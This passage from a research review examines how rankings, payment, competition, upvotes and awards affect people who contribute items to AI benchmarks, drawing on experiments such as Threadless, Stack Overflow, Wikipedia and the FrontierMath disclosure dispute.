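The rankings made participants feel more competitive. On a nine-point scale, the average rating was 2.0 without ranks, 3.4 points higher with private ranks and 3.8 points higher with public ones. Participants with ranks also felt less close to their group. Yet they shared only slightly fewer answers, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

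| Feedback on the quiz | Estimated drop in answers shared, out of ten | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Private rank | 0.36 | −0.69 to 1.41 |
| Public rank with photographs | 0.01 | −1.12 to 1.15 |
| Private rank and a bonus for the winner | 0.64 | −0.45 to 1.72 |

The intervals include a moderate loss of more than one answer in ten. Heursen calculates that the experiment had only a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Buser and Dreber found in an earlier online experiment, where competing for pay reduced later contributions to a public good. So the result is good evidence that helping did not collapse, but the experiment could well have missed a small decline.

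The results still differ strikingly from those of the points experiment, most likely because the Zurich quiz was over before sharing began, so helping could not change anyone's rank. Helping also took little effort and happened only once, and it was secret, so participants could not share answers to look generous. They shared more when they were confident in their answer and when they expected others to share too, much like the conditional cooperators in public goods games.

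Helping a newcomer after a ranked contest has closed doesn't affect the helper's rank in that contest. If the leaderboard runs all year, though, helping someone fix a faulty item may move that person up the list, and it takes time the helper could have spent on another item.

### How much the winner gets

Grosch, Ibañez and Viceisza (2022) varied the stakes directly in *Competition and prosociality*. They worked with 619 employees of a banana exporter in Ghana and analyzed the 539 who gave complete answers. The employees played a public goods game in anonymous pairs, assembled ballpoint pens for eight minutes, and then played the game again without knowing what their partner had done the first time.

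Pay for the pens followed one of three rules. Under competition, whoever in the pair made more pens got the higher payment. Under a threshold rule, anyone who made at least 40 pens got it. Under the third, it was assigned at random. The higher and lower payments were either 15 and 5 Ghanaian cedis or 12 and 8. A day's wage was about 18 cedis, so the larger gap was more than half a day's wage and the smaller one less than a quarter.

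With the large gap, contributions to the public good were 5.6 percent lower under competition than under the threshold rule. With the small gap, competition did not reduce them. Much of the drop came from winners, who gave less than people who had earned the same amount by reaching the threshold. Losers gave about as much as people who had missed the threshold. Grosch and colleagues suggest that beating someone makes people feel entitled to keep more.

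The effect is modest and the evidence for it is not very strong. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes and controlled for the workers' backgrounds. They also couldn't distinguish how competition affected contributions from how random pay did, so unequal earnings may explain part of the effect. But competition didn't raise the number of pens either, and the company decided against competitive pay.

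The threshold rule is a useful model for benchmarks. If an organiser offers co-authorship of the benchmark's paper to the ten people who contribute the most items, the eleventh gets nothing, even if they are only one item behind the tenth. Offering co-authorship to everyone with at least ten accepted items would reward similar work without requiring anyone to beat a colleague. The Zurich bonus, by comparison, was only about an eighth of what participants earned on average, which may be another reason they kept helping one another.

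### When rivals rate one another

Many benchmark contributors also review other people's submissions. Those competing for a prize at the same time have a reason to judge their rivals harshly. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, looked for such harsh judging on Threadless, a website where designers enter weekly T-shirt contests and anonymously rate each other's designs from 0 to 5 stars. Their data cover 38 million ratings by about 75,000 designers over ten years.

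Some designs deserve 0 stars and some people are harsh critics, so a low rating isn't evidence of sabotage. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared the ratings each designer gave in weeks when they had a design in the contest with the ratings they gave in other weeks. They also compared the ratings that the same design received from rivals and from designers who weren't competing that week.

On average, designers were slightly more lenient when they were competing, and were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a rival 0 stars. But skilled designers were up to about 6 points more likely to give other skilled designers 0 stars when both were competing. They remained lenient towards weaker designers, who were no threat. By the paper's estimates, leniency turns into sabotage roughly where both designers are of average skill.

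A larger prize made competing designers rate their rivals less honestly. When Threadless doubled its weekly prize from $500 to $1,000 in 2005, the probability that a competing designer would give a rival 0 stars rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to designers who weren't competing. The designs also improved, judging by the ratings of designers with nothing at stake.

Designers were much less subtle when rating their own work. About three quarters of them rated their own designs, and 97 percent of those ratings were 5 stars. When the site began to drop low-scoring designs early, designers started voting for themselves sooner, which suggests they were acting strategically and not just out of pride. But self-promotion changed the top-rated design in only 1.4 percent of contests, because nearly everyone did it. Sabotage changed the top-rated design in an estimated 12 percent of all contests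 and a quarter of close ones.

Sabotage was also correlated with who came back. Designers in the lowest fifth by skill were about 16 percent less likely to enter the next contest if they had received one standard deviation more sabotage, while those in the highest fifth were about 12 percent more likely. Strong designers may take a harsh rating as a sign that they are a threat, whereas beginners may conclude that their design was bad. The researchers had to estimate sabotage statistically, and the correlation may not be causal, but a benchmark that needs new contributors should be wary of losing beginners this way.

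This study comes closest of these to work on a shared benchmark, because the designers chose to take part and could leave at any time. The main difference is that a star rating takes one click and needs no explanation, whereas a reviewer who rejects a pull request in a public repository usually has to give reasons, which makes sabotage riskier. Delay is harder to detect, since a reviewer can leave a rival's submission unread for a month and blame a busy schedule.

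### Which benchmark rankings are most likely to do harm

The riskiest design would combine a large prize for the top item writers, a leaderboard that shows only item counts, and contestants reviewing each other's submissions. No study has tested that combination on a benchmark. The evidence on who judges whom is the strongest, because it comes from real contests and includes a change in the prize. The evidence on what a ranking displays comes from a large experiment, but its participants gave away points instead of time. The case for keeping the gap between winners and losers small rests partly on the fragile result from Ghana, though the Threadless prize increase also supports it.

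An organiser who wants a ranking can avoid the worst of this fairly easily. A leaderboard can show reviews, confirmed error reports and help for newcomers next to item counts, although crediting that work fairly is harder. Contributors competing in one round can review submissions to another, so that they never judge their direct rivals. This may be difficult for a benchmark on a narrow subject such as weapons chemistry, where the few people qualified to review an item may all be competing. In that case, paying outside reviewers or dropping the prize may be better.

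## Do payment and competition weaken people's own wish to contribute?

Payment and contests can change why people contribute as well as how much. A doctor who writes test items because she thinks the work matters may, once someone offers her $5 an item, come to see it as badly paid work and stop. This effect is called crowding out. In laboratory experiments, payment can reduce people's interest in tasks they already enjoy, and a very small payment can produce worse results than none. But in a large field test with blood donors, rewards increased donations and did no lasting harm. Competition seems to do harm mainly when people lose or feel pressure to win.

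### Rewards that feel like control

According to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people enjoy an activity more when they feel that they chose it (autonomy) and are good at it (competence). If a reward feels like an attempt to control them, it lowers their sense of autonomy, and they enjoy the work less. If it feels like information about how well they did, it raises their sense of competence, and they may enjoy the work more.

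An organiser can use the same sum to control contributors or to inform them about their work. For example, $20 for every item that follows a template and arrives by Friday is mostly a means of control. If the organiser instead tells a contributor that her item exposed a failure in three systems, and adds $20 as thanks, he is mostly informing her.

*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes the classic test, which Deci ran in 1971. College students played with a puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, only one group earned money for solving it. In the third, nobody earned money, and the students who had earned it earlier spent less time on the puzzle than the others. Deci concluded that payment had reduced their intrinsic motivation.

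A meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments of this general kind. Rewards for taking part reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by 0.40 standard deviations, so the average rewarded person spent less time on it than about two thirds of the unrewarded group. The drop was 0.36 when the reward was for finishing the task and 0.28 when it was for doing the task well. According to the theory, rewards for good work cause a smaller drop because people also take them as a sign that they are competent. Praise increased the time people chose to spend by 0.33.

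When people were rewarded for taking part or finishing, their self-reported interest fell less than half as much as the interest they showed through their behaviour. The experiments also mostly measured what people did shortly afterwards, so they provide little evidence about whether a volunteer would still be reviewing code six months later.

Another limitation is that most of the research behind the effect used tasks that people enjoyed from the start, as Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*. Inventing a question that a chatbot gets wrong can be fun, and payment might spoil that. The risk is smaller for tasks like checking 400 labels, which people seldom enjoy.

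### Rewards that blur what a good deed shows

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain crowding out with a model in which people care about what their good deeds reveal about them, and payment makes the deeds reveal less. The model does not assume that rewards make work less enjoyable.

Suppose a contributor works h hours at a pay rate of y. In slightly simplified notation, her payoff is:

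payoff = (v + m × y) × h − C(h) + A × E(v | h, y) − G × E(m | h, y)

Here v is how much she values helping, m is how much she values money, and C(h) is the burden of the work. E(v | h, y) and E(m | h, y) are what observers would guess v and m to be if they knew her hours h and her pay y. A is how much she wants to look generous, and G is how much she wants to avoid looking greedy.

The observers can be friends, colleagues, employers or the contributor herself, who later infers what kind of person she is from what she did. The model can therefore apply even to anonymous work.

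Bénabou and Tirole let the burden rise as k × h² / 2 and assume, to begin with, that everyone has the same image concerns. Observers can then work out v + m × y from someone's hours, but they can't separate its two parts. When y is zero, people who work longer must be more generous. When y is positive, they may just want the money more. If generosity and love of money vary independently, observers credit generosity with only a fraction ρ of any difference between people:

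ρ = 1 / (1 + θ²y²)

θ is the spread of m across people divided by the spread of v. Higher pay makes ρ smaller, so an extra hour of work does less for a contributor's reputation. Average hours are:

H = (average v + average m × y) / k + A × ρ − G × θ² × y × ρ

A worked example shows how this can make pay backfire. Let k = 1, average v = 4, average m = 1, θ = 0.2, A = 15 and G = 0, which are close to values Bénabou and Tirole use for a graph.

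| Pay rate y | Hours from generosity and money | Hours from wanting to look generous | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 9 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 11 | 5.1 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 14 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 15 | 19 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

Each extra unit of pay directly adds one hour of work. But between pay rates of about 0.9 and 6.8, it also removes more than one hour of the work people do to look generous, so total hours fall. Apart from a slight gain at very low rates, people work more than they would unpaid only when pay exceeds about 13. If nobody cared about looking generous, the last column would equal the second, and higher pay would always increase total hours.

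In general, a larger reward lowers contributions when

average m / k < [2Aθ²y + Gθ²(1 − θ²y²)] / (1 + θ²y²)²

The left side is the ordinary incentive effect of more money, and the right side is the loss of image. When y is close to zero, the condition reduces to average m / k < Gθ². So even a tiny reward can backfire if people strongly dislike looking greedy and differ much more in their love of money than in their generosity.

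In the model, zero pay means zero profit after subtracting the value of people's time. For a specialist whose time is worth $200 an hour, the problem therefore arises at around $200 an hour, where contributing stops being a sacrifice and becomes profitable. Esposito and Zhang's pay records suggest that professionals can already earn more from AI evaluation work than from their main jobs. A benchmark that matched those rates might weaken its volunteers' wish to look generous, but it would then be hiring ordinary paid labour and might not need that motive.

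In the model, payment can also change who contributes, by attracting people who care about money and driving away some who came to help. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which payment for blood brought in new donors but reduced donations by regular ones. A benchmark that starts paying could likewise receive as many items as before, but from less committed people.

Publicity raises a similar suspicion. If some people crave attention more than others, observers start to wonder whether a highly visible contributor is generous or just likes being seen. Under some further assumptions, the model implies that when publicity is already very high, the image benefit grows only with the cube root of publicity, so making contributions eight times as visible would double the benefit.

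Small standard gifts avoid much of the problem. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why charities give donors mugs and umbrellas. These gifts are cheap and worth about the same to everyone, so accepting one is little evidence of greed, and the logo shows other people that the owner donated.

### What payment did in experiments

Gneezy and Rustichini tested small and larger payments in two experiments. In the first, 160 students in Haifa received a fixed fee for attending and then answered 50 questions from a university admissions test. Some got nothing extra, and others got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. In the second, 90 pairs of high-school students collected door to door for charity and earned either nothing or a share of what they collected.

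| Experiment | No extra pay | Small pay | Larger pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: average correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel); 34.1 (3 shekels) |
| Charity: average shekels per pair | 238.7 | 153.7 (1 percent) | 219.3 (10 percent) |

In both experiments, people who received a small payment did worse than those who received none. Larger payments helped in the quiz, but in the charity experiment people paid 10 percent did no better than those paid nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any mention of money makes people treat a task as a commercial deal and put in little effort if the deal is bad.

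These experiments provide weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The differences between no pay and small pay were significant only at the 10 percent level. Much of the gap came from people who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 students offered 0.1 shekel gave fewer than 16 correct answers, compared with six of the 40 offered no extra pay. Without these students, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the charity experiment, nine of the 30 pairs offered 1 percent collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. But the best ten pairs offered 1 percent also collected much less than the best ten unpaid pairs, so people giving up doesn't explain the whole effect. Each pay rate covered just two groups of 15 pairs, and a badly organised group could account for part of the difference.

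Other students then played the employer and decided whether to offer the small payment at their own expense. In the quiz experiment, 46 of 53 offered it, and in the charity experiment, 19 of 25 did. A benchmark organiser with a small budget could easily make the same mistake.

Bénabou and Tirole report a blood donation experiment that fits the image explanation better. In it, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a donor programme. Some were offered no money, some could earn about $7, and some could keep the $7 or give it to a cancer charity.

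| Offer | Women who joined | Men who joined |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52 percent | 28 percent |
| Payment | 30 percent | 37 percent |
| Payment, with the option to donate it | 53 percent | 33 percent |

The rise among men was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more than men about appearing caring, so payment reduces what they gain from donating by more, and the charity option restores it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much participants cared about their image, and each of the six groups was small.

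A benchmark could cheaply copy the charity option by letting contributors donate their fee to a cause they choose. This may not always work, because, as Bénabou and Tirole note, people sometimes hesitate to refuse a reward in public when others may suspect them of showing off.

Larger field tests give more reason to pay people. In *Rewarding Volunteers*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2014) worked with the American Red Cross to offer people $5, $10 or $15 gift cards for giving blood. The offers increased donations, and larger cards had a larger effect. Some donors had only switched from other blood drives or changed the date of their donation, so the gain was smaller than it first seemed. But the researchers found no long-term effects, which is evidence against the idea that payment permanently weakens people's wish to give. These results may not apply to benchmarks, though, because writing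 a good test item requires much more judgement than giving blood, which is a brief, standard task.

Cerasoli and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, with 212,468 people in all. They found that intrinsic motivation better predicted how well people did a task, while incentives better predicted how much they did. Item quality and careful review may therefore depend more on contributors' interest, while a bounty may be enough to get a lot of items.

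Intrinsic motivation was also a weaker predictor of performance when incentives depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues compare this to crowding out, but it could also happen without any loss of enjoyment. If pay makes everyone work hard, people who enjoy the task no longer perform much better than others.

Poor work under an incentive isn't necessarily a sign of crowding out either. *Incentives, Distortions, and Peers* (Gallen, Gallen and colleagues, 2016) studied paid callers who raised money for an American charity. Callers on commission secured 50 percent more pledges than callers on a flat rate, but the donations that arrived were 17 percent lower, excluding outliers. The callers were pursuing what the charity paid for, which they could have done without losing any interest in the cause.

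### What competition does to enjoyment

Self-determination theory predicts that competition can strengthen or weaken intrinsic motivation, because winning makes people feel competent while pressure to win makes them feel controlled. Reeve and Deci (1996), in *Elements of the Competitive Situation That Affect Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this by having college students compete at solving puzzles. Winners were more intrinsically motivated afterwards than losers. But when the experimenters pressured people to win, even the winners lost some interest.

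This matters more on a contributor leaderboard than in a contest between two people, because most people in a ranking of 200 contributors see that many others are ahead of them. A fixed threshold avoids this, because everyone who reaches it learns that their work is good.

Murayama and Elliot's (2012) meta-analysis, *The Competition–Performance Relation*, examined performance rather than enjoyment and found almost no overall relation between competition and how well people perform. They attribute this to two effects that roughly cancel out. Competition makes people want to do better than others, which helps their performance, but it also makes them afraid of doing worse, which hurts it. A contest can therefore encourage confident contributors and discourage nervous ones even when its average effect is near zero.

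People can also keep enjoying a task while becoming less willing to help. Winning seemed to make Grosch and colleagues' pen-makers in Ghana slightly less generous, even though it should make people feel competent. An organiser who only asks contributors whether they still like the work could miss such a change. The Ghanaian result was fragile, and none of these studies involved benchmark contributors, so competition's effect on losers is a stronger argument against it than any general loss of goodwill.

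### What surveys of open-source contributors show

Contributing to open-source software is more like benchmark work than solving puzzles or donating blood is, because contributors need skill, reviewers can reject their work, and volunteers often work alongside paid staff. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) covers 41 studies of people who contribute to open-source projects and similar efforts, such as citizen science and online contests. Its main analysis combines 178 correlations from 29 samples of 9,632 people altogether.

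They separated effort, such as hours worked or code submitted, from people's stated intention to keep contributing. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect relation.

| Motive or trait | Correlation with effort | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | .24 | .40 |
| Feeling part of the community | .28 | .53 |
| Altruism | .21 | .53 |
| Reputation | .26 | .36 |
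| Career and skills | .11 | .22 |
| Money | .25 | .25 |
| Needing the product, or returning help | .16 | .25 |
| Skill, or confidence in it | .25 | .32 |

All the correlations are statistically significant except the one between effort and needing the product or returning help (.16). The correlation between money and intention (.25) comes from only three samples and was no longer significant when the researchers added two more.

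Omidmand and Nosratabadi then grouped enjoyment, community and altruism as intrinsic motives, and reputation, career and money as extrinsic ones. Intrinsic motives correlated at .21 with effort, and extrinsic motives at .28. (The group figures aren't averages of the rows above, because different studies measured different motives.) The difference was not significant, so these data don't show that either kind of motive is more closely tied to effort. Both correlations are also weak. Squaring them shows that intrinsic motives account for about 4 percent of the differences in effort between people, and extrinsic motives for about 8 percent.

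Intrinsic motives correlated much more strongly with intention (.49) than with effort, while extrinsic motives correlated at .32 with intention and .28 with effort. A likely reason is that an employer who pays someone to work on a project also sets aside hours for it, while a volunteer who loves the project still has to find the time. People may also exaggerate noble motives in surveys. When researchers measured effort from platform records instead of people's own reports, the correlation with intrinsic motives fell from .25 to .17, while the correlation with extrinsic motives stayed at .28.

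The contrast in the gaps is less certain than the averages suggest. Only three samples measured both outcomes for both groups of motives, and the result is not statistically significant without one dissertation's correlation of .89 between altruism and intention. The contrast is still a good reason not to plan a benchmark's workload around how many people say in a survey that they would love to help. Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend smaller tasks with clear instructions, which might turn more of that goodwill into work.

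The correlation between money and effort was .34 in studies that measured actual payment, but only .17 in studies that measured how much money people wanted or expected. This suggests that pay works partly by freeing up time. The correlation was .32 in open-source software and .05 in the other settings, where payment more often meant a prize that only some contestants could win.

The desire for reputation had a correlation of .35 with effort on platforms with a reputation system, such as public points, ranks or badges, and .00 on platforms without one. Only three samples came from platforms without a reputation system. Judging by their sizes, they seem to be an early open-source survey and two online contests, so the difference may have as much to do with contests as with points and badges. People who want recognition may work harder when others can see what they do, but they may also choose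 platforms that offer recognition, and people who contribute a lot may start to care about their reputation as a result.

### Why these correlations can't rule out crowding out

Omidmand and Nosratabadi tested for crowding out in three ways. In one test, enjoyment and money had a positive correlation of .21 across 11 samples. If money displaced enjoyment, people who receive or value money should enjoy the work less. In another, the effect of money varied less between studies than the effect of enjoyment. The researchers had expected it to vary more, because people see payment differently in different settings.

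The remaining test was invalid. It compared how closely enjoyment was related to effort in places with and without monetary rewards. The correlation was .10 with rewards and .51 without. Crowding out could explain this gap, but three of the four samples without rewards came from a single article on citizen science, so anything unusual about that article's projects, participants or questions could also explain it. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of money.

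The positive correlation between enjoyment and money doesn't show whether payment reduces enjoyment either, because it compares different people. Imagine four volunteers who rate their enjoyment at 9, 8, 5 and 4 out of 10. A company hires the two keenest, and being paid lowers their ratings to 7 and 6. They still enjoy the work more than the two unpaid volunteers, so the correlation is positive even though payment reduced their enjoyment.

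Surveys can also miss the people whom payment harmed most, because people who lost interest and left the project are unlikely to answer a questionnaire about it. To detect crowding out, researchers would have to follow the same people from before payment starts until after it ends, and compare them with similar people who were not paid. Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend following contributors when a firm hires them or a platform introduces bounties.

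Roberts, Hann and Slaughter (2006) followed developers on the Apache projects, a large family of open-source programs, over time and found that pay did not undermine their motivation. Pay and status were associated with higher contributions, but intrinsic motivation was not. This is encouraging for benchmarks that employ maintainers, but it may not apply to those that pay $5 for each accepted item, because a steady salary probably feels less controlling.

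### When a company profits from the work

Contributors may also lose interest when someone else profits from their work. In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, learning that a company profits could lower v, the value a person sees in helping, because more of the benefit goes to shareholders. It could also make volunteering look less generous and more like free labour for a rich firm. Under self-determination theory, people could feel less autonomous if they learn that others are using their work in ways they never agreed to.

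The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how this can come up in AI evaluation. The research group Epoch AI built it by paying mathematicians for problems. In December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the benchmark, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch in January 2025 that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

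Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure whether they would have contributed had they known. Payment evidently had not stopped them from caring who would use their work.

These are statements from six people about what they might have done, so we can't use them to estimate how many contributors a benchmark would lose. They also combine several complaints. A mathematician might object to OpenAI profiting, to it seeing the problems before its own models took the test, or to the secrecy. Disclosing the funder at the start would have ended the secrecy and let people with the other objections decline. FrontierMath tests ability, not safety, and contributors to a safety benchmark could object more strongly if they joined to hold AI companies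 to account.

Better evidence about behaviour comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free use. In 2020, it released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use to train AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. Those in the dataset left the site at a higher rate and uploaded new pictures more slowly. The reaction was stronger among professionals and among photographers with more of their work in the dataset.

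The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the two groups may account for some of the gap. The professionals' stronger reaction also suggests that fear of competition was part of the reason, since an image generator could take away their paid work. A lawyer or doctor who writes benchmark items might have a similar fear if developers can train on those items. Hiding items from developers would reduce that risk, but contributors also need to know before they start who pays for the benchmark, who can see their items and what those people may do with them.

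## Do votes, thanks and awards keep people contributing?

An upvote, a maintainer's thanks for an error report, or an award for a newcomer can recognize contributors without ranking them against each other. The evidence on this kind of recognition is better than for most other incentives, because researchers have randomly given votes and awards to volunteers on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. A single anonymous vote made people somewhat more likely to contribute again over the next few weeks, and a public award kept more newcomers to the German Wikipedia active for about a year. Badges, levels and streak counters have had less consistent results, because people often contribute less once they reach the goal.

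### One anonymous upvote

An upvote on a Stack Overflow post gives the person who wrote it 10 reputation points and moves the post up the site's listings, so more people see it. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) tested how upvotes affect the people who receive them. Between June and October 2022, a script picked new questions at random and gave each zero, one or two anonymous upvotes. The first vote arrived within six hours of posting, and users could not tell it from an ordinary vote. The final sample had 22,856 users with one question each, of whom 3,287 received one vote, 3,432 two and 16,137 none.

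| Within four weeks | No upvote | One or two upvotes | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1 percent | 28.8 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3 percent | 18.4 percent | 12.9 percent |

A second upvote had no detectable further benefit, though the experiment was too small to detect a slight one. First-time posters, about 30 percent of the sample, responded much like everyone else.

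By twelve weeks, the effect on asking had shrunk to 1.1 percent and was no longer significant. The effect on answering was 6.4 percent and still significant, but that figure counts anyone who had answered a question since the vote, including someone who answered once in week two and never came back. Wachs and colleagues also looked at weeks four to eight alone, for users whose questions had no answer at the start, and found no effect on answering. The votes seem to have produced some extra answers in the first month, but there is little sign that they created a habit.

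### Was it the vote or the answer it attracted?

An upvote on a question might directly encourage the person who asked it. It might also make the question more visible, so that someone answers it and the asker wants to help someone in turn. To separate these effects, Wachs and colleagues studied the 18,564 users whose questions had no answer at the start. Among them, upvotes raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points and the chance of asking another question by 2.7 points.

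Getting an answer can explain at most about a fifth of the effect on asking again. To explain all of it, getting an answer would have to make people about 34 points (2.7 / 0.079) more likely to ask again. Among users who received no experimental vote, those who got an answer were only 6.8 points more likely to ask again than those who didn't. For answering other people's questions, the required effect is 29 points and the observed difference is 18.7, so getting an answer could explain up to about two thirds of the effect. That share is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 31 to 98 percent.

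The calculation assumes that the observed differences don't understate the effect of getting an answer. This is reasonable, since people who ask good questions probably get more answers and also take part more anyway. Upvotes had no detectable effect on the 4,292 users whose questions already had an answer, which is harder to explain if the vote itself was encouraging. However, the estimate for this group is imprecise, and an effect on asking as large as the one in the main group is just barely within its range.

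Even the direct part of the effect may not come from feeling appreciated. The vote also triggered a notification, which may have brought people back to the site, and its 10 points increased the median user's total by 67 percent.

Getting a reply seems to matter more than getting views. Among users who got no experimental vote, about 28 percent of those whose questions were answered went on to answer someone else's question, compared with about 9 percent of those whose questions went unanswered. The rate was almost the same whether many or few people had viewed the question. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a short email from someone who has run a safety benchmark may encourage its author more than a download counter.

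### The users who went missing

Wachs and colleagues planned to follow 33,600 users but lost about a third of them, mostly because people deleted their questions. They lost 32.8 percent of the users without an upvote, 31.5 percent of those with one and 28.5 percent of those with two. People tend to delete questions that nobody answers, so the upvotes probably prevented some deletions. The users who remained in each group are therefore not fully comparable.

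To see how much this could matter, the researchers removed the surplus users from the group that had kept more of them, first assuming that all the surplus users had contributed again and then that none had. The two assumptions give the lowest and highest possible effects.

| Compared with no upvote | Asked again | Answered someone | Did either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two upvotes | −1.3 to 2.8 points | −1.2 to 2.9 points | 0.2 to 4.3 points |
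| One upvote | 1.2 to 3.0 points | 0.9 to 2.8 points | 2.4 to 4.2 points |
| Two upvotes | −3.7 to 2.7 points | −3.3 to 2.1 points | −2.1 to 4.3 points |

The benefit of a single upvote holds even in the worst case, but the combined figures of 6.3 and 12.9 percent do not. Wachs and colleagues nonetheless describe their results in general as robust to the losses. The worst case is extreme, and the true effects are probably positive, but the comparison of one upvote with none is more reliable.

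### Upvotes for answers

*Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) reports a similar experiment on people who answer questions, which is closer to the work a benchmark needs. Jiang took 12,182 Stack Overflow users who had recently posted a reasonable answer and gave a random half of them one anonymous upvote three days after they posted it.

Within 21 days, 30.5 percent of these users posted another answer, compared with 26.1 percent of the others. Nearly all the gain came in those three weeks, but the gap was about the same after four months, so the votes had not just brought forward answers that people would have written later. The new answers were about as long as those from the other group, and askers accepted them about as often. The votes did not make people ask more questions.

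Wachs and colleagues finished their experiment just before ChatGPT's release. Jiang's ran in late 2023 and early 2024, when ChatGPT was already drawing people away from Stack Overflow. A vote evidently still encouraged people after many others had stopped taking part.

Jiang explains the effect with a model in which people use past votes to guess how well their next answer will do:

expected upvotes = (k + S) × θ / (1 + n × θ)

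Here n is the number of answers a person has written, S is the number of upvotes on those answers, and k and θ describe what the person expected before writing any. If k and θ are both 1, someone with 3 answers and 1 upvote expects 0.5 upvotes for the next answer, and one more upvote raises this to 0.75. For someone with 30 answers and 10 upvotes, one more upvote raises the expectation only from 0.35 to 0.39.

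The data only partly fit the model's prediction that a vote matters most to beginners. The vote raised the chance of another answer by 2.5 percentage points for people with one or two earlier answers, 4.4 points for those with three or four, 6.3 points for those with five to ten, and 3.8 points for those with more than ten. The model doesn't explain why the newest people responded least. Perhaps many of them came to the site with one thing to say and had already said it.

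Reputation points also unlock privileges on Stack Overflow, such as voting or commenting anywhere. If people worked mainly for these privileges, passing a threshold should have weakened their motivation, because the next one is further away. But people whom a vote carried past a threshold still became 4.0 percentage points more likely to answer, compared with 5.5 for people whom a vote brought close to one, and the difference was not significant. In Jiang's simulations, 84 percent of contributors would still contribute without any privileges, but only 26 percent would without "social" motives. Those motives include everything else people like about reputation points, from status to the pleasure of helping, so the result doesn't show that people contribute for status.

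### Awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors can thank one another with barnstars, which are small images posted on the recipient's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave a barnstar to a random half of 200 editors who were among the most active 1 percent on the English Wikipedia and had never received one. Over the next 90 days, they report, the median recipient did 60 percent more editing than the median editor in the other half. (The published medians, 2.94 and 2.21 times each editor's output in the month before the award, differ by 33 percent. The difference is 60 percent if both totals include that earlier month and it is subtracted from each.) Fourteen of the 100 editors without a barnstar made no further edits, compared with five of the recipients.

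In a 2014 follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt also gave barnstars to less active editors, though these were still in the top tenth by activity. The awards again increased the work of the top 1 percent, but the less active recipients did no more than before and tended to quit sooner than similar editors without an award. This is worrying for benchmarks if most of their contributors contribute only occasionally.

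Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, found the opposite among newcomers to the German Wikipedia. Every month for eleven months, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers and gave an "Edelweiss with Star" award to 150 of the remaining newcomers, chosen at random. A message on each recipient's page announced the award, and an official page listed the winners' pseudonyms. The analysis covers 4,007 newcomers.

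| Period after the award | Active with award | Active without award |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42 percent | 35 percent |
| First quarter | 52 percent | 47 percent |
| Second quarter | 34 percent | 31 percent |
| Third quarter | 27 percent | 24 percent |
| Fourth quarter | 26 percent | 23 percent |
| Fifth quarter | 21 percent | 20 percent |

All the differences except the last are significant. Gallus measured activity in each quarter separately, so these results are better evidence of a lasting effect than the running totals from Stack Overflow. Thank-you notes don't fully explain the difference, because a gap of five points remained in the first month even when Gallus excluded the award's page and the recipients' own pages. Recipients were also more likely to join discussions on talk pages (19 percent against 13 percent), where editors coordinate their work. The award may have led them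 to see themselves as members of the community.

The two sets of results may differ because of who gave the award. A barnstar in these experiments was a message from one user, while the Edelweiss came from a named group of experienced editors. The group also told recipients that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month. The editors and the two Wikipedias differed too, so this is only a guess. Gallus warns against relying on a single surprising experiment. She calculates that if only one in twenty such ideas were true, a significant result like this would be right about half the time.

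A benchmark that got the same effect would keep about seven more of every 100 newcomers active in the following month. That is well worth the effort of sending a message, but a project with 15 newcomers a year would keep about one extra person.

Awards can also influence what people make. Burtch and colleagues found that Reddit users posted more after receiving Gold awards, which users buy for one another's posts. Wachs and colleagues note in their review of this work that recipients also moved towards content similar to what had won. Someone who receives an award for a trick prompt may likewise write more prompts like it, which is a drawback for safety benchmarks because they are short of tests for unfamiliar dangers.

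### Badges, levels and streaks

A badge goes to anyone who meets a fixed standard, such as making 80 edits. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues found in *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013) that Stack Overflow users do more of the rewarded activity as they get close to a badge, then return to their old habits soon after earning it.

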